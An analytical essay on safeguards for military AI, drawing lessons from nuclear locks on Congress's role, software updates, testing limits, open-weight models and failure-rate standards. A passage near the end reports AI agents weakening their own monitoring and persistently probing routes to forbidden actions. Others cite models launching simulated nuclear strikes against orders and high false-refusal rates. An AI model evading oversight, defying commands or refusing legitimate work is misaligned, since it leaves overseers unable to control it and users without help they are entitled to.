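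A hypothetical weapon picks a wrong target once in 200 attacks during trials. The company that built it is best placed to measure that rate and to say when it might rise, while a commander is best placed to say what the weapon would gain and how often soldiers do worse. Their knowledge does not settle whether the error rate is acceptable, and both have an interest in the answer because the company wants to protect its reputation and the commander wants to win the war.

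The proposal's weakness is that legislatures are slow and much of the evidence is secret. A law written around this year's models could be obsolete before the armed forces had finished implementing it. Until Congress acts, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the decision to the department, because the clause allows any use Congress has not forbidden. Congress's inaction therefore permits use, even though no member has voted for it.

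### What an act of Congress would and would not settle

Hegseth wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the destiny of the armed forces. The Constitution also gives Congress the power to make rules for them. A limit enacted by Congress would fully answer his complaint about "unelected tech executives".

Settling who has the authority to impose a safeguard would not reduce the delay it causes. General Lemnitzer's objections to nuclear locks were never about Kennedy's right to order them, and they all remained after Kennedy did so. Similarly, an AI approval step that makes a defence miss one missile in five will do so whether it is required by a company's contract, a Pentagon directive or a unanimous Senate vote. How much a safeguard reduces readiness depends only on how well it is designed.

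Senator Mark Kelly's amendment on human authority over lethal force and the Senate panel's rules on autonomous weapons are early steps. Both chambers must still agree on a text, and the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. The effect will depend heavily on the wording, because "human authority" could mean that a person approves each attack, or that a commander sets limits before release, as the Pentagon's directive allows. Only a requirement to approve each attack would add a delay at the moment of firing. A rule about lethal force would not settle the dispute over surveillance.

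If Congress did ban a use, the ban would apply to every supplier, because a contract for "all lawful uses", the wording Hegseth demanded, does not cover illegal ones. Hegseth would keep his clause, and Anthropic would no longer need its own. The ban would also stop competitors from winning business by offering to do without the limit, which no single company's terms can do, however firm.

Congress could also change the supply-chain law. Under the 2010 act, the threat must come from an adversary who subverts a system, and copying that requirement into the 2018 act would protect a supplier that openly declines a use. The Pentagon could still stop buying from it. The majority wrote that Hegseth had made "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every contractor's use of Claude, and a narrower law would give him less freedom to make such a break. The delay and expense seem acceptable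 in a dispute over contract terms. They might not be if the department suspected a supplier of spying but could not yet prove it was hostile, so an amendment should leave the government some temporary power to act on suspicion.

A statute is harder to correct than a contract, so it should go into less detail. Kennedy's order, NSAM 160, did not specify how a lock should work, so engineers were free to replace the early models as they found faults. A law could likewise list the decisions that need a person's approval and exempt the defence of ships and bases against sudden attack, which the Pentagon's directive already exempts from its senior review. The armed forces would then have to work out how to get that approval in time.

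## What changes when the safeguard is software, often replaced and widely copied?

Engineers will mostly use software to carry out whatever Congress or the Pentagon requires of military AI, and software is easier to change than a lock inside a warhead and far easier to copy. Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962, and some still had none in 1974, partly because workers had to fit a device to each weapon. Those devices stayed in place once fitted, whereas an administrator can add a safeguard to an AI system and remove it a few days later.

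Because software can be corrected quickly, a bad safeguard does less harm. Suppose a new filter wrongly blocks 20 proper requests a day at one headquarters. If engineers correct it in five days, the headquarters loses 100 answers. If the correction had to wait two years for new hardware, it would lose about 14,600. General Lemnitzer's warning about hurried locks applies less to a filter, which a commander can try for a week in an exercise and then drop. The warning still applies where a single wrong refusal could do lasting harm, such as during a rescue.

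A good safeguard is also less likely to last, for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each month that somebody weakens it, whether by mistake, to meet a deadline or because users complained. It has a 54 per cent chance of lasting a year and a 29 per cent chance of lasting two. Removing a PAL required access to a guarded weapon, whereas changing a software setting may leave no trace except in a log, if anyone keeps one.

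Operators can make a safeguard harder to loosen than to tighten. A rule might let one administrator tighten a filter but require two to loosen it, with the looser setting expiring after three days unless they renew it. A commander could still relax the filter within minutes in a crisis. Because the stricter setting might return in the middle of an operation, the system would have to warn users well beforehand. Operators also need to protect the update system, because an intruder who controls it could remove a safeguard from every connected copy at once.

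### What an administrator can edit

How quickly a safeguard can change depends on where it sits. The times below are rough.

| Safeguard | What it is | How it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction | Text that the operator places ahead of every request | Someone edits the text, in minutes |
| Permission | A setting for what a user or program may do | An administrator changes it, in minutes |
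| Filter | A separate program that checks requests or answers | Engineers adjust or retrain it, in days or weeks |
| Trained behaviour | Tendencies in the model's weights | A new model usually replaces the old one, after weeks or months |

If a model is told in its instructions that its users dispose of bombs and need answers about explosives, it will often answer, but its training may still lead it to refuse. Filters are easier to change. Anthropic updated the biology filter on Claude Fable 5 in August without replacing the model. A trained refusal takes longer to fix because the supplier has to train another version and, as the court record on Claude shows, the Pentagon then tests it before use.

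An officer who keeps getting false refusals is better off if they come from a filter rather than the model's training, because engineers can fix a filter in a week. But an impatient headquarters can also switch a filter off in a minute. It seems sensible to train in the few refusals that should never change, such as refusing to help build a nuclear weapon, and to leave everything that depends on the mission to filters and permissions.

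### Why a new model reopens the tests

Testing an edited filter is fairly easy, because engineers can run the old and new versions on the same saved requests and check only the decisions that changed. If 150 decisions out of 10,000 changed, and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes twelve and a half hours.

A replacement model changes the wording of almost every answer, so comparing its answers with the old model's no longer narrows down which ones to check. Checking all 10,000 answers at five minutes each takes about 833 hours, or 104 working days for one person. Software can sort the answers first, but somebody then has to check the sorting.

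Testers also cannot assume that a newer model has kept its predecessor's strengths or lost its faults. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 87 per cent of the army veterans' difficult questions, and the later GPT-5 Mini refused 95 per cent.

The safeguards around a new model also need new tests, because engineers wrote the instructions and tuned the filters for the old model, and reviewers learned its mistakes. Suppose the old model often mistook school buses for military trucks, so reviewers learned to check trucks more closely. The new model gets buses right but sometimes mistakes ambulances for troop carriers. It may be more accurate overall, but the approval step could catch fewer of its errors in the first weeks because reviewers are still checking trucks most closely. PALs did not have this problem, since a crew that had practised with a lock would find the same one there the next year.

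The Department of War says staff also built hundreds of thousands of AI agents on top of the Pentagon's models in the first six months of its GenAI.mil platform. Each agent has its own instructions, which a new model may follow differently. Testing 200,000 agents for ten minutes each would take about 33,000 hours, so nobody will test them all. Most of them probably do harmless office work. An administrator could sort the agents by what they can do and test only those that can send orders, change records or handle targeting data.

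### Thirty days from release

Under the January memo from the Department of War, the Pentagon's AI office must arrange deliveries so that the latest models are in use "within 30 days of public release". Meeting this deadline is to be a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that wants longer tests could lose business to one that doesn't. The memo sets the same deadline for every level of the armed forces and does not distinguish between a model that fills in travel forms and one that helps choose targets.

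The department has good reason to adopt new models quickly. If a new model makes fewer mistakes than the old one, testing it for longer means relying on the worse model for longer. An enemy may also be using the newest model to look for weaknesses in American networks. According to the memo, the department should not be working with models that are "months or years old", and using models that old is a real handicap in a field that moves this fast.

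The dates in Raschka's (2026) comparison of leading models, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, imply that Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June and Fable 5.1 at the start of September, 84 days apart. Fable 5.2 was out by early December. A 30-day test of each new model would fill more than a third of such a gap. If three suppliers released models at that pace, testers would receive a new one about every four weeks, before the previous test had ended, so they would never finish.

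In the example above, five reviewers could check 10,000 answers in thirty days, or about 21 working days, but that would leave no time to fix what they find and test again. The Pentagon, meanwhile, has cut its testing staff. Its independent office for operational testing had 126 authorised civilian posts until May 2025, when Hegseth ordered a cut to 30, and it had recovered to 45 by that September, according to Military Times (2026). The congressional watchdog GAO warned that the office will struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continues. That office deals with weapon systems in general, not mainly with language models. But *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

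Experience so far suggests that a deadline does not shorten testing. When the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, officials said that ChatGPT and others would soon follow. In mid-June, the plan was for "early July", according to Kelley and Konkel (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'*. ChatGPT arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. This is imperfect evidence about the 30-day rule, because a first product from a new supplier should take longer than an update. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that both newcomers cleared Impact Level 5, a standard for systems that hold sensitive unclassified data. That clearance concerns data security rather than refusals or errors, so a model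 that has it could still give a bad answer about a target.

The rule would be much easier to meet safely if testing began before the public release. A supplier that handed over a model 60 days before release would give the department 90 days in all, just as unlocking a warhead early meant that nobody had to enter the code in the last few minutes. GAO has recommended something similar for weapons programmes, which blame some of their delays on problems found in testing. It argues that better policies could turn testing from a reactive job into one that informs development. Companies may hesitate to share an unfinished model, and testers would have to repeat some tests after last-minute changes.

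The department could also keep the old model running next to the new one. Office staff might switch within 30 days, while targeting staff could compare both models' answers and switch once the new one had proved better at their work. If the new model then failed, they could return to the old one in minutes. Running both would take more computing capacity, which is already short. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that "we don't have the capacity" (quoted in Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

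### From guarded weapons to three million users

The officers were arguing over PALs for warheads that the services counted, guarded and signed for, and a missing warhead left an empty space where it had been.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* that GenAI.mil is meant for three million military and civilian workers. At a conference Harper covered, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said that 1.7 million people had used it and that about half a million did so nearly every day. Graham (2026) reports a higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The platform now handles unclassified work, and Mazol said the department would extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks. Harper also reports that more than 100,000 people use Maven, the targeting and command system.

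On this scale, even a small change has large effects. Suppose the half-million heavy users each send ten requests a day, and a filter wrongly refuses 0.2 per cent of them. That is 10,000 false refusals a day out of five million requests. A careless update that raised the rate to 2 per cent would produce 100,000 on the first day, across every service at once. A design fault in a PAL would also have spread, but only as fast as workers could install the devices, and somebody might have noticed it after the first hundred installations.

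Software companies often limit the harm from a faulty update by sending it to a few users first. If 1 per cent of the heavy users got the faulty filter, they would meet about 1,000 false refusals on the first day, enough for engineers to notice the fault and stop the release. Releasing in stages is an easy way to protect against common-mode failure. It also slows urgent repairs, so the department would need a way to skip the stages when the filter already in use is causing harm.

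Central updates do not reach everything, either, because contractors build models into their own products. A planning tool, for example, may run an older version behind a different filter. The January memo requires designs that let another company replace a component without the original contractor's help. This should make it easier to repair a safeguard across many products, but somebody can also replace the model and leave a filter that nobody has tested with it.

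### What a host controls, and what a copy escapes

A company or government that runs a model on its own computers can edit the filters, decide which users may ask about explosives, cut off a stolen account and keep logs of what people ask. If the model proposes a bad target, investigators can use the logs to find everyone who received similar advice. Most of the safeguards that can change in days depend on running the model this way.

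A developer gives up that control by publishing the model weights. On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was available only as a hosted service, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted the company's promise to release the weights by 4 November. For the next 12 days, Moonshot could in principle see how people used the model and block them. After it published the weights on 4 November, anyone with enough computing power could run a private copy, train away its refusals and keep no logs. Moonshot can publish a better version, but it cannot make anyone install it or take the old one back. Licence terms still apply, but they would probably do little to restrain a hostile army.

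These copies are not far behind the best hosted models. For each open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), Raschka found the day a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

| On 3 December 2026 | Score | Closed model that first reached that level | Days behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (best open-weight model) | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
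| Amazon Ergo (best American open-weight model) | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

The best closed model, Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days of its lag have passed since then. The lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model, and then drops.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 tests, that open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers may have trained some models on material close to the public questions. If so, the longer estimate is more accurate for an unfamiliar military task. Raschka also points out that companies may reach these scores earlier with models they have not released.

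A safeguard that works by keeping a capability from an enemy therefore lasts only roughly three to ten months once the capability is on public sale. Safeguards on a force's own conduct do not expire this way. For example, an approval step that keeps an American unit from bombing a clinic works just as well after the enemy has downloaded a similar model.

Downloadable weights can weaken a military's own safeguards, however. An analyst whose approved model keeps refusing may turn to an unapproved one on a laptop, where nobody logs the requests. In the tests on battle scenarios, the small models that run on laptops almost never refused, and most of their plans broke the law of war. A headquarters that sets its filters too tightly may push its staff towards these models, so the false refusal rate matters even to people who care mainly about restraint.

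If a unit holds the model's weights, its copy keeps working when jamming cuts the link, and no supplier can switch it off. But keeping the weights with the unit gives away much of the control, as keeping a PAL code there did. Losing a vehicle to the enemy is worse than losing a code book, because headquarters can change a code but can't take back the weights. Engineers can encrypt the weights and have the computer erase its key if someone tampers with it, much as the more advanced PALs disabled a weapon after too many wrong codes. This protects the model better if it is switched off when the enemy captures it than if it is running.

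Copying a model's weights also leaves the original file in place. A guard who counts the warheads in a bunker every day will notice a theft, but counting files would not reveal that someone had copied one. Access logs may show the copying, so they partly serve the same purpose as the daily warhead count.

### What the United States told the Soviet Union

If copies spread anyway, it might be worth giving a rival the safeguards too. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024), a study of when states help others secure their nuclear weapons, describes how the United States did this with PALs, the locks on its nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about them, although the two countries were aiming nuclear weapons at each other. Locks on Soviet weapons would make it harder for a rogue officer to fire one at Americans, without weakening American forces.

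Ding argues that the technology affects whether such help is possible. Engineers can understand the idea of a coded switch in the arming circuit from a short description and then build their own. More complex devices are harder to share because recipients need know-how that comes from working closely with the people who made them. They may also need to discuss how the weapon works, which both sides want to hide. Sharing these devices therefore requires trust between the scientists.

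China is one of Ding's harder cases. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that after the political opening of the early 1970s, China was a latecomer "eager to learn" about civil nuclear safety and security. The Americans were eager to work with it. Relations are now much worse. The two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says strategic competition has derailed official engagement. Experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

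Ding's distinction suggests sharing only those AI safeguards that a rival can use without learning how to build a better model or get around American limits.

| Safeguard | What a rival would learn | What could be shared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-person approval for the gravest decisions | A procedure | All of it |
| Exercises with planted errors | How to find out whether reviewers are paying attention | The method, without the results |
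| Slow recovery of permission to fire after jamming | How long to jam, if it knew the settings | The principle, without the settings |
| Filters | Which requests get through, if it saw the test cases | The general design |
| Refusal training | Methods that may also make a model follow orders better | Very little |
| A weapon's limits on area and time | Where and when to hide | Nothing |

The procedures at the top are closest to the early permissive action link (PAL), because a short description is enough to convey them. Refusal training is more like a complex lock, since the skills used to train a model to decline a request can also be used to train it to carry one out reliably.

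Even in the easy cases, sharing a safeguard can help a rival fight. A PAL did not make a Soviet warhead more destructive, but exercises that make Chinese reviewers more careful would also make Chinese strikes more accurate, so that fewer hit hospitals and more hit American ships. The safest safeguards to share are those that keep a system from acting without an order, because they don't make ordered attacks more effective. There is some reason to want rivals to have them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which language models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands.

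### When only one side holds back

Graham reports that Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The argument is that if American forces wait and Chinese forces do not, the only result is a stronger China. Many people also apply this argument to safeguards in general.

Whether the objection that an enemy without the safeguard gains an advantage holds depends on how much the safeguard weakens a force in combat. Suppose an approval step makes an air-defence unit miss two of every 100 incoming missiles but prevents it from shooting down three friendly aircraft. The unit may well be better off with the step even if no enemy ever adopts one. If the step instead makes it miss 20 missiles and saves one aircraft, an enemy without such a step has a real advantage, and the objection is right. Attacks at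 machine speed make the second case more common, so the objection is strong against approval of each shot in missile defence, but weak against logs, logins and tests done before a war, which have little or no effect on how well a force fights.

The United States also fitted its nuclear locks without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. American leaders wanted control of their own weapons whatever the Soviets did. An army has similar reasons to keep its drones from attacking its own troops.

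If a safeguard would put a military at a disadvantage in combat, both sides would have to accept it together, and each would want proof that the other had done so. Fujimoto and Benz explain how inspectors got such proof under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 looked like the permitted SS-25 from the outside, so experts built equipment that told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. They argue that no comparable measurement exists for an AI system. Research into how models work inside has not reached the point where experts on both sides would accept its findings. Fast updates make the problem worse, because a rival could show inspectors an approval step and switch it off after they left. Negotiation is also slow, so the models under discussion might be obsolete before anyone signed.

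Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, which rely on openness and cooperation without agreed limits. Sharing a safeguard is one such measure. American officials did not need to inspect Soviet warheads after telling Moscow about PALs, because any lock the Soviets fitted made Americans safer, and if they fitted none, the Americans had lost very little.

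## What follows if AI has no single catastrophic failure to design against?

American officials could usefully tell Moscow about their nuclear locks because both governments feared the same event, a nuclear explosion that nobody had ordered. Agreement within the United States on that danger also let engineers judge a design's safety by the probability of such an explosion, and in 1968 the Pentagon set a maximum for that probability. Military AI can fail in many ways, and most of them have no agreed measure.

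### One in a million of what?

According to Weaver, an early Pentagon study assumed that the public would accept accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended limiting the yearly chance of an accidental explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. A second study estimated that with weapons loaded on aircraft, the chance of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in a decade was one in five, roughly 2,000 times the first study's limit over the same period.

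By 1967 a typical requirement limited the chance of a detonation from a failed component to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or per accident. Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, worried about how critics might read it. Stevens explains that if the figure applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 of them, the national risk would be about one in 100, which no official could defend.

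Sandia's engineers had meant one in a million per accident. In a letter of 14 March 1968, Walske therefore set two limits on the chance of a premature nuclear detonation:

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation
- one in a million per accident or exposure, in abnormal conditions such as a crash or fire

For 10,000 weapons, the first limit implies a total risk of about one in 100,000. Weaver writes that essentially the same standards apply today. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) misstates the 1968 standard as an annual risk of one in a million for a whole arsenal.

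Both limits cover only malfunctioning components, and only before the weapon receives the "pre-arm" signal that begins its deliberate preparation for use. They do not cover a crew that fires without orders. Stevens later asked a small group what risk of scattering plutonium the public might accept in return for better safety and control. He ended the work because deliberate unauthorised acts were so hard to assess.

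Setting a measurable aim also did not ensure that every weapon met it. In the mid-1970s, a formal review found no analytical way to show "how 'unsafe' a weapon was" in some accidents. As late as 1990, only half the stockpile had the safety design that Sandia developed after Walske's letter.

### What three accidents changed

The 1961 crash at Goldsboro alarmed Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, who later said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had prevented an explosion. As the aircraft broke up, cords attached to the bombs pulled out their safety pins. Sandia had already designed a modification that would have helped, but the Air Force had not installed it. After the accident, officials withdrew that type of bomb from deployment until crews had modified it.

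In January 1966 a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs hit its refuelling tanker over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosive in two of them went off on the ground and scattered plutonium. American teams shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation to the United States, and Spain refused to let nuclear-armed flights resume over its territory. An Air Force committee under the physicist Edward Teller recommended studying a mechanical safety feature to reduce the chance of a nuclear explosion in an accident.

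Two years later, another B-52 with four bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland and burned. The next day, the Pentagon cancelled its airborne alert programme, which kept armed bombers in the air. But senior defence officials had been trying to end the programme for years, and Thule gave them the opportunity, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013). Stevens adds that the flights were costly and that missiles had taken over the most urgent targets. Walske's letter came less than two months after Thule, but his discussions with Sandia had begun in 1967, so the crash cannot have prompted those discussions.

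None of the three accidents caused a nuclear explosion, but designers still learned a good deal from them because everyone agreed which disaster had nearly happened. The accidents at Palomares and Thule also caused harm that Walske's limits did not cover, since a bomb that scattered plutonium without a nuclear explosion had met those limits. Sandia studied a bomb whose conventional explosive would survive a crash, but it would have been heavier and several inches wider, and Stevens thought the Air Force would probably not want it.

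### Many failures, and no agreed count

Military AI may pick the wrong target, give a commander bad advice, provoke an enemy into escalating or, if it is an agent, exceed its orders. Testers can count wrong targets if they know the correct ones. Bad advice is harder to count because nobody can fight the same battle again with better advice. Escalation depends on how the enemy interprets an action, and judging whether an agent exceeded its orders requires knowing what the person who gave them meant.

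The acceptable number of failures differs too. No accidental nuclear explosion is acceptable, but an AI targeting system could make terrible mistakes and still be an improvement. People bomb the wrong buildings without AI, as American forces did in Afghanistan before Maven helped choose targets. To tell whether a system is an improvement, investigators would need the error rate without it.

The strike on a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, shows how hard it can be to learn from such a failure. It killed at least 123 children, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

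American media reported in September that Pentagon investigators blamed faulty intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI for a US strike on an Iranian primary school. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), gives the details. Analysts had identified the site as military years earlier. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Palantir's Maven system to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

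Each of these causes suggests a different remedy. If the unconnected record mattered most, the military should link its databases, and AI was almost incidental. If staff trusted Maven too much, they need training and time to check its proposals. If they misunderstood what it did, the military has to make somebody responsible for checking the age of the data. Any one of these remedies might have saved the school, so asking what would have prevented the strike does not identify a single cause. Palantir may be right about its own duties, but if staff relied on Maven for a check that Palantir had not agreed to provide, nobody may have done the check.

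Goldsboro had several causes too, but Sandia's engineers took parts of the bombs to their laboratory and wrote a detailed report the next month. The report stayed secret for decades, but people designing later bombs could use it. Investigators began the Minab inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also cites CNN's report that the military delayed a related intelligence review. In July, lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). O'Connor reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released them. Engineers have changed Maven to flag inconsistencies, but outsiders cannot judge whether this was the most important repair.

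### When the guarded system acts

An AI agent can act against its own safeguards, a kind of failure that nuclear designers never had to consider because a bomb does not try to get around its safety switch. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed a series of cases in which its AI agents had misbehaved, including some in which an agent weakened the monitoring it was under. The disclosures do not show how often a military agent would do this.

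This undermines the usual way of calculating safety. Suppose a system has many possible routes to a forbidden action, and each is closed 999 times in 1,000. An accident that tests one route has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding it open. An agent that keeps trying because it has a task to finish might test 500 routes. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one is open is about 39 per cent.

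Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, expects that enforcing what advanced agents must not do will be far harder than directing them towards particular tasks. Shanahan is a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, so this warning does not come from an opponent of military AI. Isolation, which nuclear weapon designers use to protect a warhead's detonators from stray energy, helps here too. Administrators can keep an agent away from the credentials and connections it would need to fire a weapon, and this works as long as the agent cannot obtain them some other way.

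### Three million clean trials

Testing can show that a failure rate is below some limit, but showing that it is below a very low limit takes a very large number of tests. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this chance falls to 5 per cent once p × n reaches about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

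| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | About 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 8,000 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed by more than half, because the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

Nuclear engineers could not run millions of crashes. If 30 weapons had been through crashes and fires without a nuclear explosion, the engineers could conclude only that the chance per accident was below about one in ten. Contractors instead calculated chances as low as one in 100 billion, but Stevens found these figures "unsupportable" because there were no data behind them. His department tried a computer program for finding every way an electrical system could fail, but even for a kitchen stove it produced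 too many possible failure paths to examine. He told his staff to put the hardware on a table, state how it would behave and invite sceptics to prove them wrong, rather than depend on arguments from probability.

The two independent barriers in a modern warhead also make testing easier. Showing that one barrier fails less than once in 1,000 accidents takes 3,000 trials without a failure, so testing both takes 6,000. Showing directly that both fail together less than once in a million accidents would take three million.

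Trials are much easier to run on software. A model might classify three million images in a day, although establishing the right answers would take people 250,000 hours at five minutes an image. A bigger difficulty is that battlefield images are not independent. Suppose the three million images come from 300 flights, and the weather, terrain and camera on each flight make the model get all of that flight's images right or all of them wrong. The tester has then run only 300 independent trials and, even if the model makes no errors, can rule out only a failure rate above one in 100.

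An enemy also chooses the software's inputs. A paint pattern that makes a tank look like a bus might appear in one in a million images before a war and on every enemy tank a month after it starts. Testers also have to start counting failures again from zero when a new model arrives.

These limits matter less for ordinary targeting errors. In the Pentagon's 2024 figures, human analysts misidentified about 16 per cent of objects. A few hundred varied and realistic trials could show whether a model does better. Testing can therefore settle many questions about common failures, but it cannot show that a very rare failure is rare enough.

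### AI in nuclear command

One use of military AI does have a single catastrophic failure to design against, which is a mistaken nuclear launch when software helps to detect an attack or advises a leader on how to respond. On 16 November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as Saltini and Pan recount in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2024). The statement is not binding. Shanahan notes that a draft of the State Department's declaration on military AI contained a similar commitment, but the published version did not.

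A government can keep such a promise and still launch by mistake. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a hypothetical automated chain from satellites and radars to a confident recommendation. A human leader then decides with no other information. In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an American warning computer, and the result looked like a real attack. The article argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data. An AI with a separate source of information might have done better, but so would a person, and the promise doesn't require either to have one.

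AI can also affect the decision from outside the nuclear system. The Air Force alone has more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence tools feed, or could feed, into them. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that AI shaped what they are told.

Saltini and Pan therefore suggest that governments keep the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year, whatever mixture of people and machines a country uses. Their model is civil nuclear power, where American regulators decided in 1986 that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of a reactor's operation. Analysts would list the events that could start an accident, such as an AI reporting a threat that doesn't exist, and multiply the chances that each later check fails.

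In an invented example, a false warning arises once in ten years. Automatic checks fail to identify one in 100 false warnings, officers fail to identify one in 100 of those that reach them, and a leader orders a launch on one in 1,000 of those that get past both. The risk is one in 100 million a year, well within the limit. But if officers trust any warning that has passed the automatic checks, and so miss half of the false ones, the risk rises to one in two million a year, five times the limit. The estimated risk therefore depends mostly on how frightened people behave in a few minutes that nobody can rehearse realistically.

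Saltini and Pan acknowledge that these methods deal poorly with human and organisational failures, and that a confident estimate may be impossible. Experience will not provide one, because eighty years without an accidental launch rule out only a risk above about one in 27 a year. An American safety official quoted by the National Security Archive wrote that the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot ever be really known". It also matters what unit the limit applies to, as Walske found. If each of the nine nuclear-armed countries just met the limit, the worldwide risk would be close to one in a million a year. The limit also covers only the "never" requirement, so a command system that could not transmit any order would meet it.

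The calculation could be useful even if its total can't be trusted. Each government would have to write down which checks it relies on and ask whether one false belief could defeat them all. That is a better reason to attempt the calculation than the figure of one in ten million, which another country could not verify.

### Grading by the worst credible outcome

A military could base the strictness of each system's safeguards on the worst harm the system could do. Software that advises on nuclear warning would have independent sources of information, be isolated, and be changed slowly, even if this reduced readiness. A targeting system would need measured error rates and human review, and a program that books travel would need very few safeguards. This is a sensible first step because it puts the most delay where a mistake would matter most. Testers also wouldn't have to prove that every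 program fails less than once in a million times.

Grading systems by their worst outcome can understate small harms that add up. Suppose a warning system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a million deaths, an average of one death a year. Suppose also that a targeting system proposes 10,000 attacks a year, and one in 1,000 wrongly kills ten people, for a total of 100 deaths a year. That method puts the warning system first. This may be right, since a country could not recover from a nuclear war as it could from ten mistaken strikes, but spending nearly all the effort on the warning system would be wrong.

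Critics made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons. Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argues that safety upgrades to warheads bought far less safety per dollar than other federal spending. The group was also arguing against new weapons facilities, and its comparison depends on accident probabilities that Sandia's engineers thought nobody could know. Still, its argument is a fair warning that a fixed focus on one disaster can divert money from spending that would improve safety more.

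The grade also depends on which failures the grader considers credible. Before Minab, an official grading the system that held the analysts' 2019 note would probably have treated it as record-keeping, with a lost file as the worst outcome. To catch such cases, the military would have to grade each system by which decisions depend on it and how many. The 2019 note would then need the same care as the targeting software, which never received the note.
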